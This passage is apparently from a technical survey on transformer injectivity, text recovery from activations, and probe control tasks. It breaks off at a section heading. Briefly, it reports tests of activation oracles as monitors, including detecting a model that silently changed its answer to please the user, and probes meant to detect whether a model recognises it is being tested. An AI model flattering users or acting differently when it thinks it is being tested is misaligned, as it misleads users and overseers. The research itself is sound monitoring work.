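Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer maps any two different prompts to different vectors at the last position of the final layer, which means the map from prompts to vectors is injective. Decoder-only transformers are the type behind most chatbots, and each position in them receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training by finitely many steps of gradient descent.

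The proof fixes two prompts, s and s′, and varies the weights, θ. Write r(s; θ) for the last vector that the model computes from s, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. The model combines sums, products, exponentials and other smooth functions, which makes h real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that sin θ is zero only at isolated points. (ReLU is zero on half the number line, so the theorem does not cover models that use it.)

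The last step is to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, the weights can pass the last token's embedding through unchanged. If they first differ at an earlier position, an attention head can copy the token there to the last position. So h is not zero everywhere, and the set of weights that make this pair collide has zero volume. There are only finitely many pairs, so the set of weights that make at least one pair collide also has zero volume, and a random initialisation lands in it with probability zero.

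The weights also avoid collisions with probability one after training. A step of gradient descent is a smooth function of the weights and is locally reversible except on a set with no volume. It can stretch and bend a region of weight space, but it can't flatten the region into a set with no volume, such as the set of weights that produce collisions.

Layer normalisation maps some different vectors, such as (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13), to the same output. But because only finitely many prompts exist, for almost all weights no two prompts produce vectors that it would merge, so no information about the prompt is lost.

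The theorem does not cover BERT, whose positions receive information from both directions. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes injectivity for such models as an open question. The theorem therefore proves the assumption Pimentel and colleagues made, but for a different kind of transformer. For the models it covers, the theorem holds before training, so an untrained transformer is already sufficient for every property of its prompts. Finding that a trained one is also sufficient is therefore no evidence that it learned anything. Proofs about the limits of causal tests also use injectivity.

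Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They ran 100,000 prompts through six models, compared the last vectors of all 5 billion or so pairs, and found no two the same. Their threshold for a collision was a distance of a millionth, and the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions. But a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, since a 50,000-word vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten words.

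### Getting the text back

An inverse may exist even if nobody can compute it. Nikolaou and colleagues provide an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt when given the vectors at all its positions in one layer. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to its position, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It runs the model with different candidates for the first token until one produces the first vector, then keeps that token and does the same for each later position in turn. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this takes at most a million trials, whereas guessing whole prompts could take 10⁹⁴.

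SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token from two larger models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

Słowikowski and Majewski tested a search that adjusts a continuous vector and picks a real token only at the end. On 100 prompts of ten tokens, it recovered 73% of prompts exactly with the standard settings and 96% with a longer search over more candidates, while SIPIT recovered them all. It most often got "the", "and", "of" and commas wrong. These are among the most predictable tokens in English and carry little information, but their embeddings lie so close together that a small error selects the wrong one.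 Names and digits are much harder to guess, but were easier to recover. In this test, how hard a token was to recover depended on the geometry of the embeddings and not on how much information the token carried.

SIPIT needs the model's weights and a vector for every token. The theorem guarantees that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the prompt from that vector to future work. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze a language model, trained a second network to reconstruct the text from the last vector of the final layer, and measured how much of the text it could recover.

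| Frozen model | Tokens recovered from 16-token texts | Tokens recovered from 512-token texts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40% | 6% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 35% | 5% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 36% | 6% |

A decoder that always guessed the most common token would also get a few per cent right, so the results for long texts show almost no real recovery. Training the network to predict the next token made little difference. At 512 tokens, the decoder recovered 5.0% from a small trained transformer and 4.7% from an untrained one. The vector's size was not the main obstacle, because when Badger trained a transformer and decoder together to reproduce the input, they recovered 43% of 512 tokens and 95% of 256.

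Badger concludes that language models retain little information about their input, but also notes that almost any model gives each text in a finite dataset its own vector. The conclusion seems to contradict the theorem because Badger counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computation, set at about 96 hours on one V100, an older graphics processor. By the definitions used here, the low scores show that the text is hard to extract, but not that it is absent.

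### How much fits in a vector

The theorem treats activations as real numbers, which have infinitely many digits. Computers store them in a fixed number of bits, often 16, and this puts a hard limit on what a vector can contain. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, state it as

L ≤ d × b / log₂ |V|

where L is the number of tokens, d is how many numbers the vector has, b is the bits in each, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Choosing one word from 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so the vector can distinguish all texts of up to about 4,200 tokens. For longer texts, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, and some prompts must share one, whatever the weights.

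The inputs that collide may all be gibberish. Ordinary text is predictable and needs fewer bits per token, so a suitable code could fit more of it into the same vector. The limit also matters much less to a reader who has the vectors at every position, since each token then has its own 65,536 bits.

Kuratov and colleagues tested how much text a model can recover from one vector. They froze the model, placed an extra vector before the text, and adjusted that vector until the model reproduced the text with at least 99% accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the larger vocabulary lowers the limit to about 3,900 tokens. The model reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens from novels. With random words, which it could not predict from patterns in English, it reproduced up to 792 tokens, about a fifth of the limit. Because the researchers optimised the vectors for each text, the experiment shows that a model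 can use a densely packed vector, but it doesn't show that the model packs its own activations so densely.

Rounding can give different texts the same representation, even when they contain far less information than the vector can store. If an attention head averages a hundred 1s and a single 0, the result is 0.99010, and adding another 1 raises it to 0.99020. In a common 16-bit format, both round to 0.9902, so the rounded average can't distinguish the two counts. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that the last token's vectors for some distinct sequences can become arbitrarily close, and finds that low precision makes this worse.

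von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, notes that finite precision breaks the assumptions of the training proof too, because stored weights lie on a finite grid. Tests on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families found no collisions at ordinary precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. With 4 bits, a modest number appeared, mostly in the deepest layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights, which leaves the activations free to take many more values. In von Strauss's tests, longer prompts also reduced how far the last vector moved for each changed token in the hardest cases, which leaves less room for rounding.

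Some architectures discard information even with perfect arithmetic. A network that averages word vectors that ignore position gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same representation. With finite precision, the capacity limit also applies to the whole fixed-size memory of recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba. In such networks, sufficiency for T can be evidence about what the network learned, because the network had to discard some information and kept what bears on T.

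### Descriptions that only recover the text

Text recovery causes problems for methods that describe activations in words. These methods give the activations of one language model to a second, which answers questions about them, such as what the first model believes or whether it is hiding something. If the second model can recover the prompt from the activations, it can answer from the prompt alone, so its answers may be correct but reveal nothing about the first model.

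Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested two methods of describing activations in words in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), using questions such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the describing model while it processes a suitable prompt. LIT trains the describing model to answer questions about activations. When Llama 3 was both the describing model and the model being described, LIT answered 64% of questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 that received the text but no activations also scored 64%. The study also had one model reconstruct the text from the activations and another answer from the reconstruction alone. This two-step method matched LIT on most tasks.

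To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the first model facts about invented people and their tastes. The first model learned the facts, but both methods scored 0% at reading them from its activations. The researchers then taught the facts only to the describing model. LIT now gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, although the first model had not been taught the facts. Some of these answers were luck, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the describing model was evidently also using its own knowledge.

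Activation oracles are a later version of LIT with more varied training. According to Anthropic's *activation oracles*, one training task is to predict the text before or after the position an activation came from, which trains them to recover text. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles on tasks where recovering nearby text would not help.

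In one test, the researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that a model had written both when solving a complete problem and when solving one with a crucial fact missing. The activations differed between the two versions, but the oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to a sum before the model wrote it, and kept giving 10 and 12 whatever the sum. In a third, it had to detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user without saying so. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), describes all three results as at or near chance.

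The oracles did better when the researchers altered the activations directly. When they pushed the activations slightly towards pirate speech, too weakly to change the text noticeably, the oracle detected the change but a model that read only the text did not. This is better evidence than a correct answer about a prompt, because the activations contained information that was missing from the text.

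*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that the result on pleasing the user understates what oracles can do. On a similar task, the original oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, but its confidence in "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was correct, giving 0.83 on the same scale. The bias toward "No" can't explain the whole gap between 0.60 and 0.83, since the 0.60 score also didn't depend on the oracle's cutoff between yes and no. The earlier test used only 20 responses, so chance may account for some of the gap.

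Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles and built a set of tests, one of which presents identical tokens from different contexts. Their oracles improved on this test, but an oracle could get a perfect score by recovering the earlier text, since differences in that text cause the differences in activations. A stricter comparison would be to train another model on everything the first model had read, without the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once and found similar performance, though they do not regard the result as strong evidence. If it holds up, oracles would add little for someone monitoring a model whose full text is available, but they could still help researchers find which activations contain which information.

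## Does a successful probe tell us about the network or about the probe?

Because a language model's activations nearly always identify the text, a powerful enough probe with enough training examples could learn to predict anything the text determines, even if the network had done none of the computation itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked what a high score shows in that case. They compared probes to craftspeople, rather than to thermometers as Alain and Bengio had, because a craftsperson's results depend on skill as well as materials.

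### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that reads each sentence in both directions through two stacked recurrent layers. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from its activations in the first layer, choosing from 45 tags. The control task uses the same activations and tags but replaces the right answers:

1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely, so that the overall proportions stay similar.
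2. Give every occurrence of a word its tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective everywhere.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind to predict these tags.
4. Subtract its accuracy on unseen sentences from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

What ELMo learned about grammar does not help with the control task. The probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag, so it can only guess the tags of words that did not appear in training.

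| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the arbitrary ones, so its tiny advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removes much of that capacity and barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but with it the large probe's selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1. Even a simple probe can memorise a lot, since the linear probe got 71% of the arbitrary tags right.

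The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The large probe was better at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and then combined them, which would mean that the probe, not ELMo, had formed the category.

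Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes less clearly for sentence structure. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%. The hidden-layer probe scored higher on the random version of this task, at 93.0%, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accepted that a researcher might still prefer it, because the bilinear probe seemed unable to extract some information about structure.

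### Which of ELMo's layers knows more grammar?

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe showed the same pattern, with 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0).

The reversal comes from the random tags, where the probe scored 71.2% on the first layer and about 65% on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can identify the word from it more easily. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can often guess the right tag. The first layer's higher part-of-speech accuracy might therefore reflect easier access to the words rather than a better encoding of grammar.

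Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Conditional probing*. They trained one probe on ELMo's input embedding of the word together with the layer under study, and another on the embedding alone, and measured how much the layer added. With a coarser set of 17 tags, the first layer added 0.22 bits and the second 0.20. When each probe was given only a layer or only the embedding, the first layer had beaten the embedding by 0.20 bits and the second by 0.16. Including the embedding therefore halved the first layer's lead over the second, from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Selectivity had correctly shown that access to the words was distorting the comparison, but it overcorrected, because it penalises a layer for making words easy to identify even if the layer also makes grammar easy to read.

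### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson about which probe to use. They took the purpose of probing to be measuring I(T; Z), and their case rests on how far a probe's score falls short of it. Let p(t | z) be the true probability of each answer and q(t | z) the probability that the probe assigns to it. The probe's cross-entropy splits into two parts:

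H_q(T | Z) = E[−log₂ q(T | Z)]

= E[−log₂ p(T | Z)] + E[log₂ (p(T | Z) / q(T | Z))]

= H(T | Z) + D

Here E is the average over the data, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. D is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. This gives the familiar lower bound on the information, with D as the shortfall:

I(T; Z) = H(T) − H_q(T | Z) + D ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | Z)

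The information on the left is the same for every probe. Only D depends on the probe, and a lower cross-entropy means a smaller D. The most accurate probe, however complicated, therefore gives the best estimate.

In their English data, for example, the part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their best probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the activations contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A simpler probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would have given a lower bound of 3.11 bits, which is also true but less informative.

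The bound applies to performance on new data, so a probe can't exceed it by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang asked whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that this is a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they contain the relevant information.

### Control functions and impossible results

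Pimentel and colleagues agreed that a probe's score needs a baseline, but they built theirs by changing the activations and leaving the labels alone. A control function c throws away part of what the activations contain. Theirs kept only the identity of the word and replaced it with a fixed vector for that word. They called the information lost the gain:

G = I(T; Z) − I(T; c(Z)) = H(T | c(Z)) − H(T | Z)

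This is how much the activations reveal about the tag beyond what the word itself reveals. By the data-processing inequality, it can't be negative.

To estimate it, one trains a probe on c(Z) and another on Z, then subtracts their cross-entropies. If D_c and D are the two probes' divergences from the truth, the result is

estimated gain = G + D_c − D

The estimate falls below zero whenever D exceeds D_c by more than the true gain. Pimentel and colleagues ran the comparison in eleven languages, trying 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. Their word vectors were fastText embeddings, which are trained on large amounts of text, and one-hot vectors, which give every word its own arbitrary code.

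| Language | Training words | Gain over fastText (bits) | Gain over one-hot (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 | 0.51 |
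| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Six of the eleven estimated gains over fastText are negative, although the true gain cannot be. In Turkish, the error in the BERT probe's estimate must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the error in the fastText probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the negative estimates to limited training data. The amount of data can't be the only cause, since the estimate was negative for Finnish with over 160,000 training words and positive for Marathi with 3,000.

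The last two columns show how large the estimation errors can be. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so the true gain over each is the same, unless fastText gives two words identical vectors. For Tamil, the estimates are −0.11 and 0.99 bits, so the 1.1-bit difference is all estimation error. fastText gives similar words similar vectors, so a probe can often guess the tag of a word that wasn't in its training data, which it can't do from an unfamiliar one-hot code. The estimated gain therefore depended heavily on how easily a probe could learn from each format, even though it was meant to measure information regardless of format.

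BERT did better on dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word and depend more on context. It gained over fastText in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 bits in English, or 12% of the labels' entropy. With perfect probes, however, even this gain would be the same for BERT as for any other network that preserves its input, because it would measure only how much information the sentence adds about a label beyond what the word provides.

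### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the design of control tasks. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the tag no longer depends on context. The best solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for any other word. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. About the plural names, they replied that the larger probe made fewer mistakes overall, so it would mislead a researcher less often.

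Hewitt and colleagues rejected the broader argument's premise that the goal of probing is to estimate mutual information. A network may do useful work by making grammar easier to read, and an unlimited probe would hide that work because it could do the same work itself. This reply to the claim that the strongest probe is always best seems right. The control task's lack of ambiguity is also less of a problem than it looks, since the task is meant to show what a probe can do without grammar and need not resemble language.

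The objection about memorising is harder to dismiss. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two Pythia language models at 19 points during training. For two of the properties tested, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, selectivity rose steadily but was negative at every point. The control's random labels depended only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations, while the real labels depended mostly on context. The negative scores therefore mean only that the real task was harder than the control, and the activations may still have contained information about sentence structure.

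The same study had the opposite problem when probes predicted statistics about short sequences of words. No sequence appeared in both the training and the test data, so memorised labels were useless and the control probes did worse than a constant guess. Subtracting their negative scores made selectivity higher than the real probes' scores. So one can't split a probe's score into selectivity, as the part due to the network, and the control score, as the part due to the probe.

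### Do the two methods have the same error?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's question and then argued that both camps' methods come to the same thing. Their defence rearranges the identity above:

H_q(T | Z) = H(T) − I(T; Z) + D

A probe's loss can be low because the activations contain a lot of information about T or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes D small. D can't be negative, so the loss can't fall below H(T | Z), however well the probe learns. Both sides are therefore partly right. A good score on new data always requires information in the activations, as Pimentel and colleagues held. But a difference between two scores, such as those for ELMo's two layers, may come entirely from D.

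To compare the methods, Zhu and Rudzicz measured selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. If C is the random label and D_C is the control probe's divergence, then

H_q(C | Z) − H_q(T | Z) = I(T; Z) − I(C; Z) + H(C) − H(T) + D_C − D

They assumed that the random labels are independent of the activations, so I(C; Z) is zero. This leaves I(T; Z), which is constant, and a difference between two divergences. The error in the estimated gain is also a difference between two divergences, so they concluded that the methods are equivalent.

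The assumption does not hold for Hewitt and Liang's control task. The labels are random when someone draws them, but after that each word keeps its label, and the activations identify the word. Z therefore determines C, so I(C; Z) equals H(C), and the equation becomes

H_q(C | Z) − H_q(T | Z) = D_C − D − H(T | Z)

With perfect probes, both divergences would be zero and selectivity could never be positive, whatever the network had learned. When selectivity is positive, it is because the random labels were harder to learn than the real ones. In this form, selectivity roughly measures how easy a property is to extract compared with arbitrary facts about words. That suits Hewitt and Liang's purpose well, but it makes selectivity a poor estimate of information.

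The experiments do not show close agreement either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement. They called this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single method gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18, which is a low standard. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a widely used survey, nevertheless reports that the two methods are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

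### When random labels give the wrong ranking

A control task can also mislead researchers about which probe learns the most on its own. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried to do without a separate probe. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, a sentence followed by one of its words. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed before the sentence, so that GPT-2 would produce the word's part of speech.

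| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods because it memorised random tags best. But on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, it scored barely above the 12.6% that comes from always choosing the most common tag, while the two ordinary probes learned much more from the same network. Li and colleagues concluded that prompting learns the least on its own and that the control task gave the wrong ranking.

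They traced the error to the assumption that only the probe can contribute to a score on random labels. When they replaced the trained GPT-2 with an untrained one, accuracy on the random tags fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe, and from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting. Training had evidently made words easier to identify and their tags easier to memorise, so part of the control score was due to the network.

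The untrained network is also an imperfect control. A prefix works through the network's own layers, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network may prevent the prefix from learning anything. If so, the 13.1% shows only that prompting needs a working network, not that a prefix learns little on its own in such a network.

### Controls for other shortcuts

A useful control has to preserve whatever shortcut a probe might take in the particular task. Word identity is an obvious shortcut for part-of-speech tagging, but other tasks have different ones. Belinkov noted that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to whole sentences. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, argues that word-based controls do not suit its probes because the identity of the token being probed gives no information about the answer.

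In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models write out their reasoning on 25 kinds of problem and saved the activations at every token. They then copied each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was now correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the activation alone, and based their controls on position.

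Activations from early in the reasoning produce the right answer more often, so a probe could beat chance just by working out the position. The researchers trained control probes on two kinds of altered label. In the "origin" control, all activations at the same position share one random label. The "within-position" control shuffles the real outcomes between questions at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. Scores run from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect.

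| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

A probe given only the success rate at each position scores only slightly above chance, so position can't explain most of the real probe's score. The real probe beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of model and task. But one of those 50 probes, for Qwen on questions about causes, scored only 0.524, while its control scored 0.482, below chance. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, can therefore be positive even when neither probe has learned much.

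The shuffling also breaks the link between an outcome and its question. If some questions are easier than others, a probe could beat this control by detecting only how easy a question is, without distinguishing good moments in the reasoning from bad ones. Shuffling outcomes only within the reasoning for each question would test for this.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) adapts the random-label control to networks that track a changing state, such as whether they have seen an odd or even number of ones. It swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, so the control labels change over time as the real ones do. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. It is hard to see how the real probes could have scored that high without information about the particular input.

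A control with random labels does not reveal whether a probe relies on a shortcut correlated with the real labels. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes that are supposed to detect whether a language model recognises a prompt as a test. A linear probe learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests almost perfectly. But when another model rewrote user requests in the format of benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test prompt written in a conversational style, which shows that it had learned the format. A control with shuffled labels would have scored about 50%, so the original probe would have looked highly selective.

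Devbunova reduced this error by changing the training data. A probe trained on tests and user requests in both formats misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. But the prompts used to train and check the probe came from the same four collections, so it may have learned a different shortcut, recognising the collections instead of the idea of being tested.

Another approach is to measure how well a probe can do from the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels and also trains a classifier on short character strings from the input, without activations. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, combined these ideas in a test for whether benchmark questions had leaked into a model's training data, and found that the correction can be unreliable. When Braun re-estimated the baseline for surface differences, it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much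 as the chance distribution used to judge the result. The study's one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun included that variation. Selectivity is also a difference between two estimates, so researchers should report the uncertainty in both.

### What follows from high selectivity

High selectivity shows that, with a given probe family and dataset, the real labels were easier to predict from the activations than the control labels were. If the control preserves a particular shortcut, high selectivity is also good evidence that the shortcut alone does not explain the result. Accuracy alone does not support either conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that high selectivity shows that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That claim is too strong if it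 means that the network has a special internal variable for the property.

Low selectivity is weaker evidence. The large probe on ELMo had a selectivity of 4.5, but the linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on the same tags and activations. A researcher who tried only the large probe might have wrongly doubted that the tags were easy to read.

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the network computed the property or copied it from the input, or whether the later layers use it.

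## How can ease of extraction be measured?

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs a few hundred examples and a simple rule while the other needs a million examples and a thousand hidden units. Selectivity partly reflects this difference by comparing accuracy on a property with accuracy on random labels, but it uses only the final scores. Several other measures are designed to account directly for the amount of data or the probe complexity needed.

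### The cost of sending the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a problem in communication. Alice has a set of activations and their labels, such as the part of speech of each word. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a trained probe, she could send all the labels in

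L = −Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | zᵢ)

bits, where p(tᵢ | zᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example i. This is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over the data. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must also pay for whatever it has learned. The total is the description length of the labels, and a short one means that the activations make the labels easy to predict.

The online code charges for learning without ever sending the probe. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on an untrained probe and a training procedure. Alice sends a first block of n₁ labels with a code that treats all m possible labels as equally likely. Both of them train the probe on that block, and Alice uses the result to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block, so the total is

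L_online = n₁ log₂ m − Σ log₂ p_b(tᵢ | zᵢ)

where the sum covers the later blocks and p_b is the probe trained on all the blocks before the one that contains example i. A probe that learns slowly makes poor predictions for longer, and every poor prediction costs bits.

For example, a probe on the xor network can get T from the pair (T xor K, K), which has four possible patterns, or from the extra slot that holds T itself, which has two. Suppose the probe predicts only by counting, so that if a pattern has appeared n times, always with the same label, the probe gives that label a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) the next time. Alice sends 16 labels in blocks of 4, 4 and 8, and the patterns occur equally often in each block.

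| Labels sent | Bits when the probe reads T's own slot | Bits when it reads the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 to 8 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 9 to 16 | 2.10 | 3.32 |
| Total | 7.76 | 9.66 |

After four labels, the probe has seen each value of the slot twice, so it gives the right answer a probability of 3/4, and each label takes 0.42 bits to encode. It has seen each pattern of the pair only once, so the probability is 2/3 and each label takes 0.58 bits. From the fifth label on, the likelier answer is always right in both cases, so accuracy is the same for the two formats, but the pair needs 24% more bits. If the key were ten bits long instead of one, there would be 2,048 patterns, so nearly all of the 16 examples would be new to the probe and Alice would save almost no bits.

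Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which does send the probe:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β Σ log₂ p_w(tᵢ | zᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights w that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution learned in training. The first term, the divergence between them, is the number of bits needed to send the weights, and weights that need little precision take few bits. The second term is the usual code length of the labels.

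### Where accuracy sees a tie

Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's random tags to study ELMo, with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 holds the word embeddings, which don't yet depend on context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Online code, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 173 kilobits | 96.3% | 302 kilobits |
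| 1 | 97.5% | 96 kilobits | 91.9% | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 115 kilobits | 89.4% | 717 kilobits |

Layers 1 and 2 differ by 0.2 points in accuracy on the real tags, and a different random seed could reverse their order. The online code is 20% longer for layer 2 than for layer 1, and this gap held across five seeds. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, yet the random tags took 75% more bits to encode. The variational code removes unnecessary units from the probe. On layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but left 272 and 260 for the random tags.

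These results do not settle which layer makes grammar more readable. The code for random tags is also shorter on layer 1 than on layer 2, so description length is confounded with word identity, as Hewitt and Liang found for accuracy. Word identity is not the whole explanation, though, because words are easiest to identify from layer 0, yet the code for the real tags is almost twice as long there as on layer 1.

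The variational and online codes mostly agreed. On seven tasks, Voita and Titov compared the trained ELMo with a copy whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. For parts of speech, accuracy on the first layer fell only from 97.8% with trained weights to 95.7% with random ones, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. For coreference, where the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the two codes disagreed about the second layer. The variational code was slightly shorter for the random layer, and the online code was shorter for the trained one. Small differences in code length therefore need as much caution as small differences in accuracy.

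An online code is longer than the code the fully trained probe would have needed, and Voita and Titov interpret the difference as the part of the code that describes the model. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a similar quantity to estimate how much structure a learner with limited computing power has absorbed from a dataset. Their estimate is roughly the area between the learner's loss curve and its final loss. A large area is undesirable in probing, where the aim is activations that are easy to read, but in choosing training data it suggests that there is a lot to learn.

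### Accuracy against complexity

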